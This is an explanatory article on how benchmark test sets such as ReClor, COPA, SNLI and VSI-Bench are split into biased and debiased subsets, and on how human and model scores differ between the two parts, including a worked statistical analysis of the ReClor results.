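# Human and Model Performance on Biased and Debiased Test Subsets, and What It Says About Difficulty

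## What is a debiased test subset?

A debiased test subset is the part of a language model test that remains after researchers remove the questions a model can answer from telltale cues alone. For example, the right option may tend to be longer than the wrong ones or to contain a particular word.

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions, most of them from the LSAT and the GMAT, the entrance exams for law and business schools. Each has a short passage, a question and four options. In one passage, where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always keep them on crash less often than drivers who switch them on only when visibility is poor. Yet laws that require everyone to keep them on all the time do not reduce the total number of collisions. The test-taker has to choose the option that best explains why.

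- A. Where headlights are optional, a quarter of drivers use them on clear days.
- B. Only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to.
- C. The places with mandatory headlights are places with frequent poor visibility by day.
- D. A mandatory headlight law is not especially hard to enforce.

The answer is B. Careful drivers crash less because they are careful, and the headlights are only a sign of it. A law can switch on every headlight in the country without making anyone more careful. To get there, a reader has to see why the two facts in the passage seem to clash, and then check each option against the clash. (D actually makes things worse, since it rules out the explanation that drivers ignore the law.)

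Someone who sees only the four options, without the passage or the question, can't solve the problem but can still do better than a blind guess. Yu and colleagues found that right options in their training questions were slightly longer than wrong ones, with an average length of 23.06 against 21.82. Some words were also correlated with whether an option was right. "Motive", for example, appeared 23 times, and about 65% of those were in right options, compared with about 25% for an uninformative word.

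Each of these cues is weak. For example, the rule "take the longest option" fails on the headlights question. In ReClor's wording (the options above are paraphrases), A is the longest option and the correct answer, B, is the shortest. But a model can combine many weak cues, and models given only the options got about 42% to 43% of ReClor's test questions right.

### Tests, scores and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, or items, with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. ReClor has the usual three-way split. Models train on 4,638 items with the answers supplied, researchers check their settings on another 500, and they keep the last 1,000 out of training as the test set, which they use for the final score.

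Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right. It means little without chance accuracy, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A score of 43% on ReClor, which has four options, would be disappointing for a law-school applicant but is suspiciously high for a model that never received the questions.

The models in the original ReClor experiments, such as BERT and RoBERTa, had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Yu and colleagues then trained them further on the ReClor training items, a step known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards whatever raises its score on those items, whether or not it is a good reason for choosing an answer. A model can therefore learn to rely on accidental patterns in how people write exam questions. The models of 2026 are far more capable than BERT and RoBERTa, which date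 from 2018 and 2019, and people mostly use them without training them on a particular test's practice items, so the 2020 ReClor scores don't describe them.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on stated items under stated conditions. It usually describes the people who took the test rather than people in general. ReClor's baseline came from ten graduate students at one university, who answered ten questions each. The choice of people can change the score a lot. On RACE, a reading test built from English exams for Chinese school pupils, the survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports 73.5% for crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 94.5% for experts. A model that scored 85% would do better than the crowd workers but worse than the experts.

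### Shortcuts

In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans became famous for doing sums. He could apparently also read, spell and keep track of the calendar, and he tapped out his answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (English translation, 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he worked out what was happening.

Pfungst varied who knew the answer. When Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time if the questioner knew what was on the card, and 8% of the time if nobody present did. In another experiment, two men each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the answers. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders, and Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could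 see the questioner and 6% of those in which he couldn't. Hans wasn't doing arithmetic but was rather impressively detecting a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realising it when the taps reached the right number.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer within a particular set of questions but doesn't require the ability the questions are meant to measure. Papers also use the terms artifacts, superficial cues and dataset bias. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains the idea with photographs of birds. A model meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds can do well by checking for water in the background, until it gets a picture of a landbird beside a lake. Whether the water counts as a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to identify habitats, the background would be the right thing to use. Some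 shortcuts reflect patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come only from how the data was collected, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others.

In language tests, the way people write the items is a common source of bias. Two papers from 2018 showed this clearly for natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million such pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, workers wrote that there were at least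 three people on the dock (entailment), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for them (contradiction).

The SNLI task is to judge how two sentences relate. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

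It could do this because workers in a hurry fall into habits. The quickest way to contradict a caption was to use a word like "no" or "nobody". To write a sentence that might be true (neutral), workers often added a purpose or a reason, and to write one that must be true (entailed), they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Length was also a clue, since half of the neutral sentences had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions contributed to these habits, because the worked example turned dogs in a field into animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

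Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their model, which also received only the second sentence, beat the commonest-label guess on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. On the other four it gained nothing, so the problem is common without being universal. They looked for "give-away" words with a simple ratio:

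p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

For a word w and a label l, this is the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word has a share near one third for each, while a word with a share close to 1 for any label strongly predicts that label. Yu and colleagues used the same ratio for ReClor, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels, which is how they got the 65% for "motive".

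A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item. If it beats chance, the items contain shortcuts. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) examined COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with two options per item. A model given only the options scored 59.6%, where chance is 50%. Even the word "a" was a cue. In training items where only one option contained it, that option was right 57.5% of the time.

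The problem persists in newer datasets. Pacchiardi and Cheke (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, showed that short word patterns can predict answers in newer multiple-choice benchmarks designed for large language models, and gave some evidence that the models use these patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that sentence pairs written by a language model also contain cues in the second sentence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

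Researchers can use a partial-input baseline to divide a test set. The items that the baseline answers correctly form the biased subset, and the rest form the debiased subset. ReClor did this with several options-only models and named the two subsets EASY and HARD.

A "debiased" test subset can still be biased. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it becomes a new cue. Pfungst had a similar problem when he tested the horse Clever Hans with blinders. The first ones were too small, so Hans could sometimes see around them, and several observers wrongly concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner.

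The EASY and HARD parts of ReClor contain different questions, so they may differ in more than their cues. Pfungst avoided this problem with the horse Hans because he could show him the same card twice, once with the cue available and once without, and keep everything else the same.

### Three meanings of "difficult"

Items are labeled EASY if models could pick the right answer from the options alone, and HARD if they could not. These names can be misleading because the labels are not based on how people did on the items.

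When people call a question difficult, they may mean that test-takers often fail it, that it is slow or takes effort, or that someone, usually an expert or the person who wrote it, judged it difficult before anyone took the test. A question is often difficult in one of these senses but not another. For example, adding up a long column of figures is slow, but most adults can do it correctly, while nearly everyone gets a good trick question wrong even though it takes only five seconds to answer.

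Exam boards routinely measure how often people get a question wrong separately from how long they spend on it. Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024), in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*, released 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each came with a difficulty figure, based on the share of examinees who got it right, and the average number of seconds they spent on it. Teams of researchers then tried to predict both from the text. The best prediction of time had an error about a quarter smaller than that of a crude baseline, but for difficulty the improvement was only about 4%. So the text of a medical question helps somewhat to predict how long it will take, but helps very little to predict how many people will get it wrong.

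Experts don't do especially well at this either. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (1981), a report from the American test-maker ETS, specialists rated questions from a test of written English. They were not very accurate even after long training, and they could not identify what made a question difficult.

In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) instead gave a language model, Claude Opus 5, hundreds of medical questions with their measured difficulty and asked it to describe what separated the hard ones from the easy ones. Its accounts included misleading clues and options that compete closely with the right answer. None of them emphasized question length, the number of options or the presence of images, which are all visible at a glance. Other models given these accounts as guidance did not consistently get better at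 ranking new questions by difficulty.

There are also several ways to judge difficulty in advance, such as by school grade, expert rating, question length or the number of reasoning steps. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared such measures and found fairly low correlations between them.

From here on, "difficult" means often failed, unless otherwise stated. This depends on who is tested, since the same items can be difficult for one population and fairly easy for another. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, people scored 67.6% when they had to supply a missing preposition without its wider context, and the language models of the 2010s easily beat them.

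When researchers removed the items with cues to the answer from ReClor and similar tests, the models of the time lost far more accuracy than people did. Some readers conclude that people and models find different things difficult, while others suspect that the way researchers picked the items caused the difference.

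## How are test sets split into biased and debiased parts?

A question can land in the biased subset because it contains a cue that reveals the answer, or because it is easy. How well a method separates these cases depends on how much of the question the sorting model receives. A model that never receives the passage can't have found the answer by understanding it. If the model receives the whole question, it could have answered correctly by using the cue or by reading the passage, and the score doesn't show which.

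### Hiding part of the question

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual way to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers choose which part of each item to keep, remove the rest from the training and test sets, train a new model on the shortened training items, and test it on the shortened test set. They train a new model because one trained on complete questions might do badly on the options alone just because it had never seen items in that form.

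A split based on a single run would let in a lot of luck, because blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option items right.

For ReClor, Yu and colleagues dealt with this by repetition. They took five language models from 2018 and 2019 (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa), gave them only the answer options, and trained each one four times with a different random seed. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the items. An item went into EASY if at least one of the five models got it right on all four seeds:

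EASY = ⋃ₘ [ C(m,1) ∩ C(m,2) ∩ C(m,3) ∩ C(m,4) ]

HARD = TEST − EASY

Here C(m,s) is the set of test items that model m answers correctly after training with seed s. The intersections (∩) keep only the items in all four of a model's sets, and the union (⋃) combines the results for the five models.

The chance of guessing right four times in a row is 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, so guessing would get about 4 in 1,000 items right on all four seeds. The models got far more: 200 for RoBERTa, 225 for XLNet, 234 for BERT, 238 for GPT and 245 for GPT-2. Together, these made up 440 different items, which became EASY, and the remaining 560 became HARD. The five counts add up to 1,142, so an average of 2.6 models answered each EASY item correctly on all four seeds. The models had many of these items in common, but none accounted for much more than half of the 440.

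Pooling lets more items qualify by luck than the 0.39% suggests, because each item now has five chances. If all five models guessed independently, about 1.9% of the items would qualify, or 19 in 1,000, which is still far fewer than 440.

A bigger worry is that the 0.39% assumes a model's guesses are independent across runs. All four runs use the same training items, so a model may well learn the same shortcut each time, such as choosing longer options. On a question where length is unrelated to the answer, this shortcut will still pick the right option about one time in four, and it will then do so on all four seeds, so repeating the runs doesn't filter out this kind of luck.

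The runs seem to have agreed a lot. GPT-2 averaged 42.6% accuracy when given only the options. If its four runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every item, all four would have been right on about 33 items. They were all right on 245. Some of this agreement must come from real cues, and some may come from shared tendencies that happened to give the right answer, but the published counts don't show how much comes from each.

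The rule is also strict about consistency across seeds, so a HARD item can have more correct answers than an EASY one. If all five models get an item right on three of four seeds, it goes into HARD with 15 successes in 20 runs. An item that one model gets right on all four seeds and the other models never get right goes into EASY with only 4. Some HARD items therefore probably contain cues that the models found most of the time.

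COPA, the cause-and-effect test, has a similar split with much less protection against lucky guesses. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* trained RoBERTa three times on the options alone. The 190 test items that the model got right in all three runs became the easy subset, and the other 310 became the hard one. Because each item has only two options, a model that guessed at random in each run would get 12.5% of the items right all three times. Its "easy" subset would have about 62 items, a third of the size of the real one.

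Partial-input splitting can also miss shortcuts, because some cues only work when two parts of an item are combined. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from the sentence pairs in SNLI. They made three copies of each pair, one for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction), and replaced the first sentence in each copy with its label. A model given only the second sentence can't beat chance, because each sentence appears with all three labels, but a model given both can copy the answer from the first.

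They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A model given only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised its score to 74.6%, so the model could now solve about 15% of the items in the "hard" subset. In one of these items, the second sentence describes a crying boy and the extra word is "camera". A person would not think "camera" contradicts "the boy is crying", but the model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction, apparently because the most similar training items had children smiling at cameras.

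The method can also make the opposite mistake and remove sound questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three popular benchmarks. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The models wrote out their reasoning, so Balepur and colleagues could examine how they chose their answers.

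Models sometimes used familiar test-taking shortcuts. One picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Asked which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belong in a kitchen. The shortcut stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also belongs in a kitchen.

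But the models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, and tried to work out what the missing question was. In the ARC cases where a model guessed at the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% in the cases where it answered wrongly. (A written explanation need not reflect how a model really chose, and some of the questions may have been in the training data.)

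Inferring a science question from its answer options takes some knowledge of science, so an options-only split made with a model like GPT-5 would throw out some items that measure what ARC is meant to test. This is probably a minor problem for the 2020 ReClor split, since GPT-2 is unlikely to have reconstructed LSAT passages from four options.

The split also doesn't show how a model given the complete item reached its answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes sentence pairs edited so that models without the context would fail. Models with the context got most of them right. A high partial-input score is a reason to suspect that a model given the complete item ignores the context, but finding out whether it does requires further experiments.

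### AFLite

Adversarial filtering removes from a dataset the items that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. AFLite, short for "Lightweight Adversarial Filtering", does this with little compute and doesn't require anyone to guess in advance where the cues are. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019) for a set of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues worked out the theory in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) and applied AFLite to SNLI and other datasets.

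The theory starts from an ideal. Take a dataset D and a minimum size n. Among all subsets S with at least n items, find the one with the lowest value of

R(S) = average over the items i in S of P(a classifier trained without i gets i right)

In other words, find the subset on which learning from some items helps least with predicting the others. Nobody can check every subset, since even 100 items have more than 10³⁰ of them. AFLite instead removes the most predictable items a batch at a time:

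1. Train a language model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data, and set that part aside for good.
2. Use this model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers, its features.
3. Split the items at random, train a linear classifier on the features of one part, and let it predict the labels of the rest. (A linear classifier just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.) Repeat this many times with new random splits.
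4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
5. Remove the k items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least τ.
6. Return to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than k items reach τ, or when the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

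For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of their 53,000 valid questions in the first step. In each round, they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 items each and removed up to 500 items with scores of 0.75 or more. Of the other 47,000 questions, 12,282 were left after filtering.

The toy example below applies the procedure to five items. The sentence pairs are shortened from Le Bras and colleagues' examples of removed and retained SNLI items, but the scores are invented. Each item gets ten predictions per round, k is 2 and τ is 0.75.

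| First sentence | Second sentence | Label | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man smiles behind a food stand | A man smiles | entailment | 10/10, removed | |
| A girl with a hat sits in the sand | The girl is wearing a hat | entailment | 9/10, removed | |
| Three men watch tennis on a screen | They watch because their brother is playing | neutral | 8/10 | 8/10, removed |
| People throw tomatoes at each other | They are having a food fight | entailment | 4/10 | 3/10 |
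| People queue at a food vendor | People wait at a nice sit-down restaurant | contradiction | 3/10 | 4/10 |

In round 1, three items score at least 0.75, but the process removes only the top two. The classifiers then train again on the remaining three items. The tennis item still scores 0.8, so it is removed too. The process then stops because no other item was above the threshold. If the tennis item's score had dropped to 0.6 after the first two removals, it would have stayed.

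This rescoring removes more of the predictable material than a single pass does. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a simpler version that used a single model to remove the most predictable SNLI items in one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% on an AFLite subset of the same size.

The tennis item contains a known shortcut, the added reason that often marks a neutral sentence in SNLI. The smiling man item is harder to judge. Entailed sentences in SNLI often repeat words from the caption, so the classifiers may have used the repetition. But the inference from "a man smiles behind a food stand" to "a man smiles" is also very easy, and a person can get it right without using a shortcut.

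AFLite cannot separate these cases because its features come from the complete item. RoBERTa received both sentences and learned to do the task during its training in step 1. If it learned the task properly for some kinds of item, the features will contain the right answer for those items, the linear classifiers will predict it, and AFLite will delete the items. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that removing items with cues could also remove "genuinely easy examples".

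In ReClor's split, by contrast, an item counts as EASY only if a model can answer it without the passage. A question with a simple passage and four options that don't give away the answer would normally stay in HARD, even if people, or a model that read the passage, found it easy. AFLite might well remove the same question.

The best evidence that AFLite catches shortcuts comes from artificial data. Le Bras and colleagues arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, so that no straight line could separate them, and then gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. On the version with the widest separation, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. A classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had therefore removed most of the cue while leaving the real task solvable.

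This is a fairly favorable test case, though. The linear classifier could not solve the real task, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the cue. That isn't guaranteed when the classifier uses RoBERTa's features for ordinary sentences.

In WinoGrande, the line between biased and debiased puzzles can be blurry. Each puzzle asks which of two things a word refers to, and most come in pairs that differ by a word or so. In one pair that AFLite removed, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting (the balls) or dull (the blocks). Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a model can match the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loves, but a person would solve it in more or less the same way. Matching positive words doesn't help a model with one of the pairs AFLite kept, which asks whether Robert, who wakes at nine,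 or Samuel, who wakes at six, had less time to get ready for school.

The items AFLite removes also depend on the adversary, the model that supplies its features. Of about 550,000 SNLI training items, AFLite kept 138,000 with features from the older ESIM model, 109,000 with BERT's and 92,000 with RoBERTa's. A description of a dataset as "debiased by AFLite" is therefore incomplete unless it names the adversary.

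*Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) compares partial-input splitting with two methods that use the complete item. The first records a model's confidence in the right answer after each pass through the training data, and treats the items with the lowest average confidence as free of bias. It has the same weakness as AFLite, since a model may be confident about an item because of a cue or because the item is easy. The second groups similar items and selects those whose label differs from most of their group, such as a pair of questions that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. This method searches more directly for items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

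Reif and Schwartz doubt that filtering can remove every bias, and they worry that the subtle ones become harder to study once the obvious ones are gone. They would rather leave the biases in the training set, or even strengthen them, and test models on the items where those biases don't help.

### Mirrored questions

Researchers can also cancel a cue by adding items instead of deleting them, as the COPA researchers did with the training set. In one original item, a stain came out of a shirt, and the task is to choose the cause. The options are "I bleached the shirt", which is right, and "I patched the shirt". The mirrored item has the same two options, but now the shirt no longer has a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is right.

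Five fluent English speakers with a background in language technology wrote 500 such items, one for each original. They were instructed to reuse as many words as possible from the original premise, keep its length and style, and avoid obvious associations between the new premise and its answer. The original and new items together form the 1,000-item training set of Balanced COPA.

Every option now appears once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. Each word therefore appears in right answers as often as in wrong ones, so the ratio p(l | w) from the word counts is exactly one half for every word. Length, tone and all other features of the options are balanced in the same way. A model that ignores the premise and always gives the same answer to the same two options will get exactly one item of each pair right.

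Keeping the options fixed while changing the premise is close to what Pfungst did when he showed the horse Hans the same card twice. It also avoids the main problem with AFLite, because it doesn't require discarding items for being easy.

Mirroring doesn't remove cues that combine the premise with an option, like the "camera" cue in SNLI. It is also slow, because someone has to write a new premise for every item, and the new items may be slightly worse than the old ones. In a check on 100 items from each version, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right on all the original items and 97% of the balanced ones, and the workers agreed with each other less on the balanced version. One of the trickier mirrored premises is "I received someone's package in the mail". The right result is taking it to the post office, but a reader who skims over "someone's" will choose the option about being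 curious.

Balanced COPA mirrors only the training set, which changes what a model can learn from it. The 190 easy and 310 hard items all come from the original COPA test set, so the two subsets still consist of different questions.

Balancing and filtering can also conflict. WinoGrande's writers produced their puzzles in pairs so that changing a trigger word would flip the answer. AFLite scores each puzzle separately, so it sometimes removed one member of a pair and kept the other. About a third of the puzzles in the filtered version are missing their counterpart.

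### Training on the test set

Some newer benchmarks ask about images and videos, but their shortcuts are often in the text. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding with videos of indoor scenes. More than half of its counting questions have an answer of three or less, so always answering "2" does quite well. In questions about the order in which objects appear, every correct answer that includes a clock lists it fourth.

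A model needs examples with answers to learn such patterns, but many modern benchmarks come without a training set. Brown and colleagues therefore use the test set itself in their Test-set Stress-Test. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, without the videos, and test it on the fifth. They do this once for each part, so every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, this bias score is the probability that the model gave to the right option.

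The amount of learnable bias varied a lot between benchmarks. Training on the other test questions raised the score of Qwen2-7B, an open language model given no visual input, by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, a test about images. The same training helped little on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. However, GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, apparently using general knowledge it already had.

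Brown and colleagues count general knowledge as a shortcut here. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 cm tall, so a model can estimate the height of one in an image without using the image.

The second step, Iterative Bias Pruning, is similar to AFLite's loop. It removes a batch of the questions with the highest bias scores, scores the remaining ones again, and repeats. It differs in the scoring model's input, which never includes the video, so a question that is easy only for someone who can see the room should remain in the test set.

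The researchers made the published VSI-Bench-Debiased with hand-written filters for each type of question, not with this loop, and cut the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362. They then tested a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same share of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 on average, so the test's smaller size doesn't explain the wider gap.

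The automatic loop did less well. With the same number of removals for each question type, it widened the gap to 14.5 points in one run and 14.7 in another. A milder version, which removed about a fifth of the questions and didn't control for type, left the gap at 12.4 points.

The hand-made filters also changed the mix of questions by removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the old and new scores partly come from different tests. Pruning can also create new patterns in the answers, and Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on the finished subset.

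Brown and colleagues checked whether different scoring models would remove the same questions. They compared the language model with a random forest, a much simpler program that combines many decision trees and uses hand-picked features such as the typical size of an object. When each model removed 200 questions from VSI-Bench, the two sets had only about 19 in common. They conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

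## How did people and models score on the two parts?

Four studies from 2019 and 2020 give scores for both people and models on two versions of the same test. Three used the language tests ReClor, COPA and SNLI. The fourth, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), compared people with image-recognition models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on a newer set that other researchers had collected in the same way.

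The models did worse on the second version every time. People did better on ReClor, about the same on COPA and ImageNet, and worse on SNLI.

| Test | Versions | People | A strong model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | EASY → HARD | 57.1% → 67.2% | RoBERTa-large: 75.5% → 40.0% |
| COPA | Easy → Hard | no scores | RoBERTa-large: 91.6% → 85.3% |
| COPA | original → Balanced | 100% → 97% | no matching score |
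| ImageNet | original → re-collected | 95.2% → 94.6% | FixRes: 95.5% → 89.6% |
| SNLI | full → filtered by AFLite | 88.1% → 77.8% | RoBERTa-large: 92.6% → 62.6% |

COPA has two rows because people and models were tested on different pairs of versions. The human ImageNet figures are averages over five people. All these models date from 2020 or earlier.

### ReClor: people scored higher on HARD

Yu and colleagues trained each model on complete ReClor items, with passage, question and options, and then scored it separately on the 440 EASY and 560 HARD test items. ("Large" in a model's name means the bigger of two versions.)

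| Test-taker | EASY | HARD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73.0% | 23.8% | −49.2 |
| GPT-2 | 73.0% | 27.0% | −46.0 |
| BERT-large | 72.0% | 32.3% | −39.7 |
| XLNet-large | 75.7% | 40.5% | −35.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.5% | 40.0% | −35.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 69.5% | 22.5% | −47.0 |
| Ten graduate students | 57.1% | 67.2% | +10.1 |

The models were close together on EASY but not on HARD. GPT got 133 of the 560 HARD items right, slightly fewer than the 140 expected from guessing. XLNet-large and RoBERTa-large got about 40%, well above chance. Yu and colleagues describe the HARD scores in their abstract as near random guessing, which is accurate for GPT but not for the two strongest models.

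With only the options, RoBERTa-large scored 69.5% on EASY and 22.5% on HARD. Adding the question raised these scores only slightly, to 72.0% and 25.2%, probably because many ReClor questions are interchangeable, such as "which of these most strengthens the argument?" Adding the passage raised them by another 3.5 points on EASY and 14.8 on HARD. So RoBERTa-large benefited from the passages, mostly on the items where the options alone didn't help it.

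The gains on HARD were uneven. The three largest models did poorly on questions about strengthening or weakening an argument, and better on questions that asked for its main point. (Training on the RACE reading test first also raised the HARD scores.)

For the human baseline, Yu and colleagues drew 100 test items at random and gave each of the ten students a different ten. The students averaged 63.0%, compared with 55.6% for RoBERTa-large on the full test set. With so few students, this 7-point gap could easily be chance. The gaps on the two parts were larger, with the students 18 points behind RoBERTa-large on EASY and 27 points ahead on HARD.

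### What 100 answers can show

Students scored 10 points higher on ReClor's "hard" questions than on its "easy" ones, which is the most surprising of the ReClor results. If the difference is real, people find the "hard" questions easier.

The published percentages come without counts, but the counts follow from the students' total of 63 right out of 100. Only one split gives both 57.1% and 67.2%, which is 24 of 42 on EASY and 39 of 58 on HARD. If the students had got two more EASY questions right and two fewer HARD ones, they would have scored 61.9% and 63.8%, and the rise from EASY to HARD would have almost disappeared.

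The standard error measures roughly how much a result would vary if the researchers repeated the test with new students and questions. For the difference between two percentages, the formula is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. For the students, this gives

SE = √( 0.571 × 0.429 / 42 + 0.672 × 0.328 / 58 ) ≈ 0.098

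or 9.8 points. The rise of 10.1 points is therefore about one standard error. If students were equally good at both parts, a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, would still turn up about 30% of the time (p ≈ 0.3). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 29.

This calculation assumes that the possible results follow a bell curve, an approximation that the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against relying on this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need it, gives p ≈ 0.40, so the evidence for a rise is even weaker.

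A bigger test could have settled the matter. By convention, researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of answers they need for each part is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With the students' scores, n is about 360. At ten questions each, that would take 72 students instead of ten. With only 42 and 58 answers, a real 10-point difference would reach significance less than one time in five.

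Yu and colleagues note that the rise could be due to the small number of students, and conclude only that people were "relatively consistent" across the two parts. Even that conclusion is slightly too strong, since the data would also fit a moderate fall.

### The gap between students and RoBERTa-large

The students' small numbers matter much less for the comparison with the models. The relevant quantity here is the interaction, which is how much the difference between two groups changes from one subset to the other. For the students and RoBERTa-large it is

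(67.2 − 57.1) − (40.0 − 75.5) = 10.1 + 35.5 = 45.6 points

RoBERTa-large answered all 1,000 test items, so the standard error of its drop is only 2.9 points. Combining this with the students' 9.8 gives

SE = √( 9.8² + 2.9² ) ≈ 10.2 points

The interaction is about 4.5 times its standard error. Under a normal distribution, chance alone would produce one this large about once in 100,000 tries. That figure is too precise for such a small sample, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the students' true scores fell by 9 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, RoBERTa-large's drop would still be almost four times as large. The other pretrained models in the ReClor experiments also had interactions of at least 45 points.

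The calculation treats the students' 100 answers as independent, although each student gave ten of them. One tired or careless student could account for several of the mistakes, so the true standard error could be larger, especially if some students got mostly EASY or mostly HARD questions. But the interaction would stay significant at the 5% level unless the students' standard error reached about 23 points, more than twice the calculated figure, which would take very strong clustering.

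Comparing the students and the models on the same 100 questions would have been better. The students' sample may have been slightly easier or harder than the full test set, although the standard error already accounts for chance in which questions they got.

So students and RoBERTa-large did respond differently to the two parts of ReClor. The calculation doesn't show why, but part of the reason may be that items went into EASY because similar models had already answered them correctly.

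### How good are people at ReClor?

The original ReClor results also list a "ceiling performance" of 100% on both EASY and HARD. Yu and colleagues assumed this figure rather than measuring it, because the questions come from carefully made exams and shouldn't be ambiguous. That is a reasonable assumption about the answer key, but it can't show whether people find the two parts equally difficult.

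Scores from real exam candidates wouldn't be directly comparable either. The original questions had five options, and Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each at random. This raises the expected score for guessing from 20% to 25%, and it makes a question much easier if the deleted option was the one that fooled most people.

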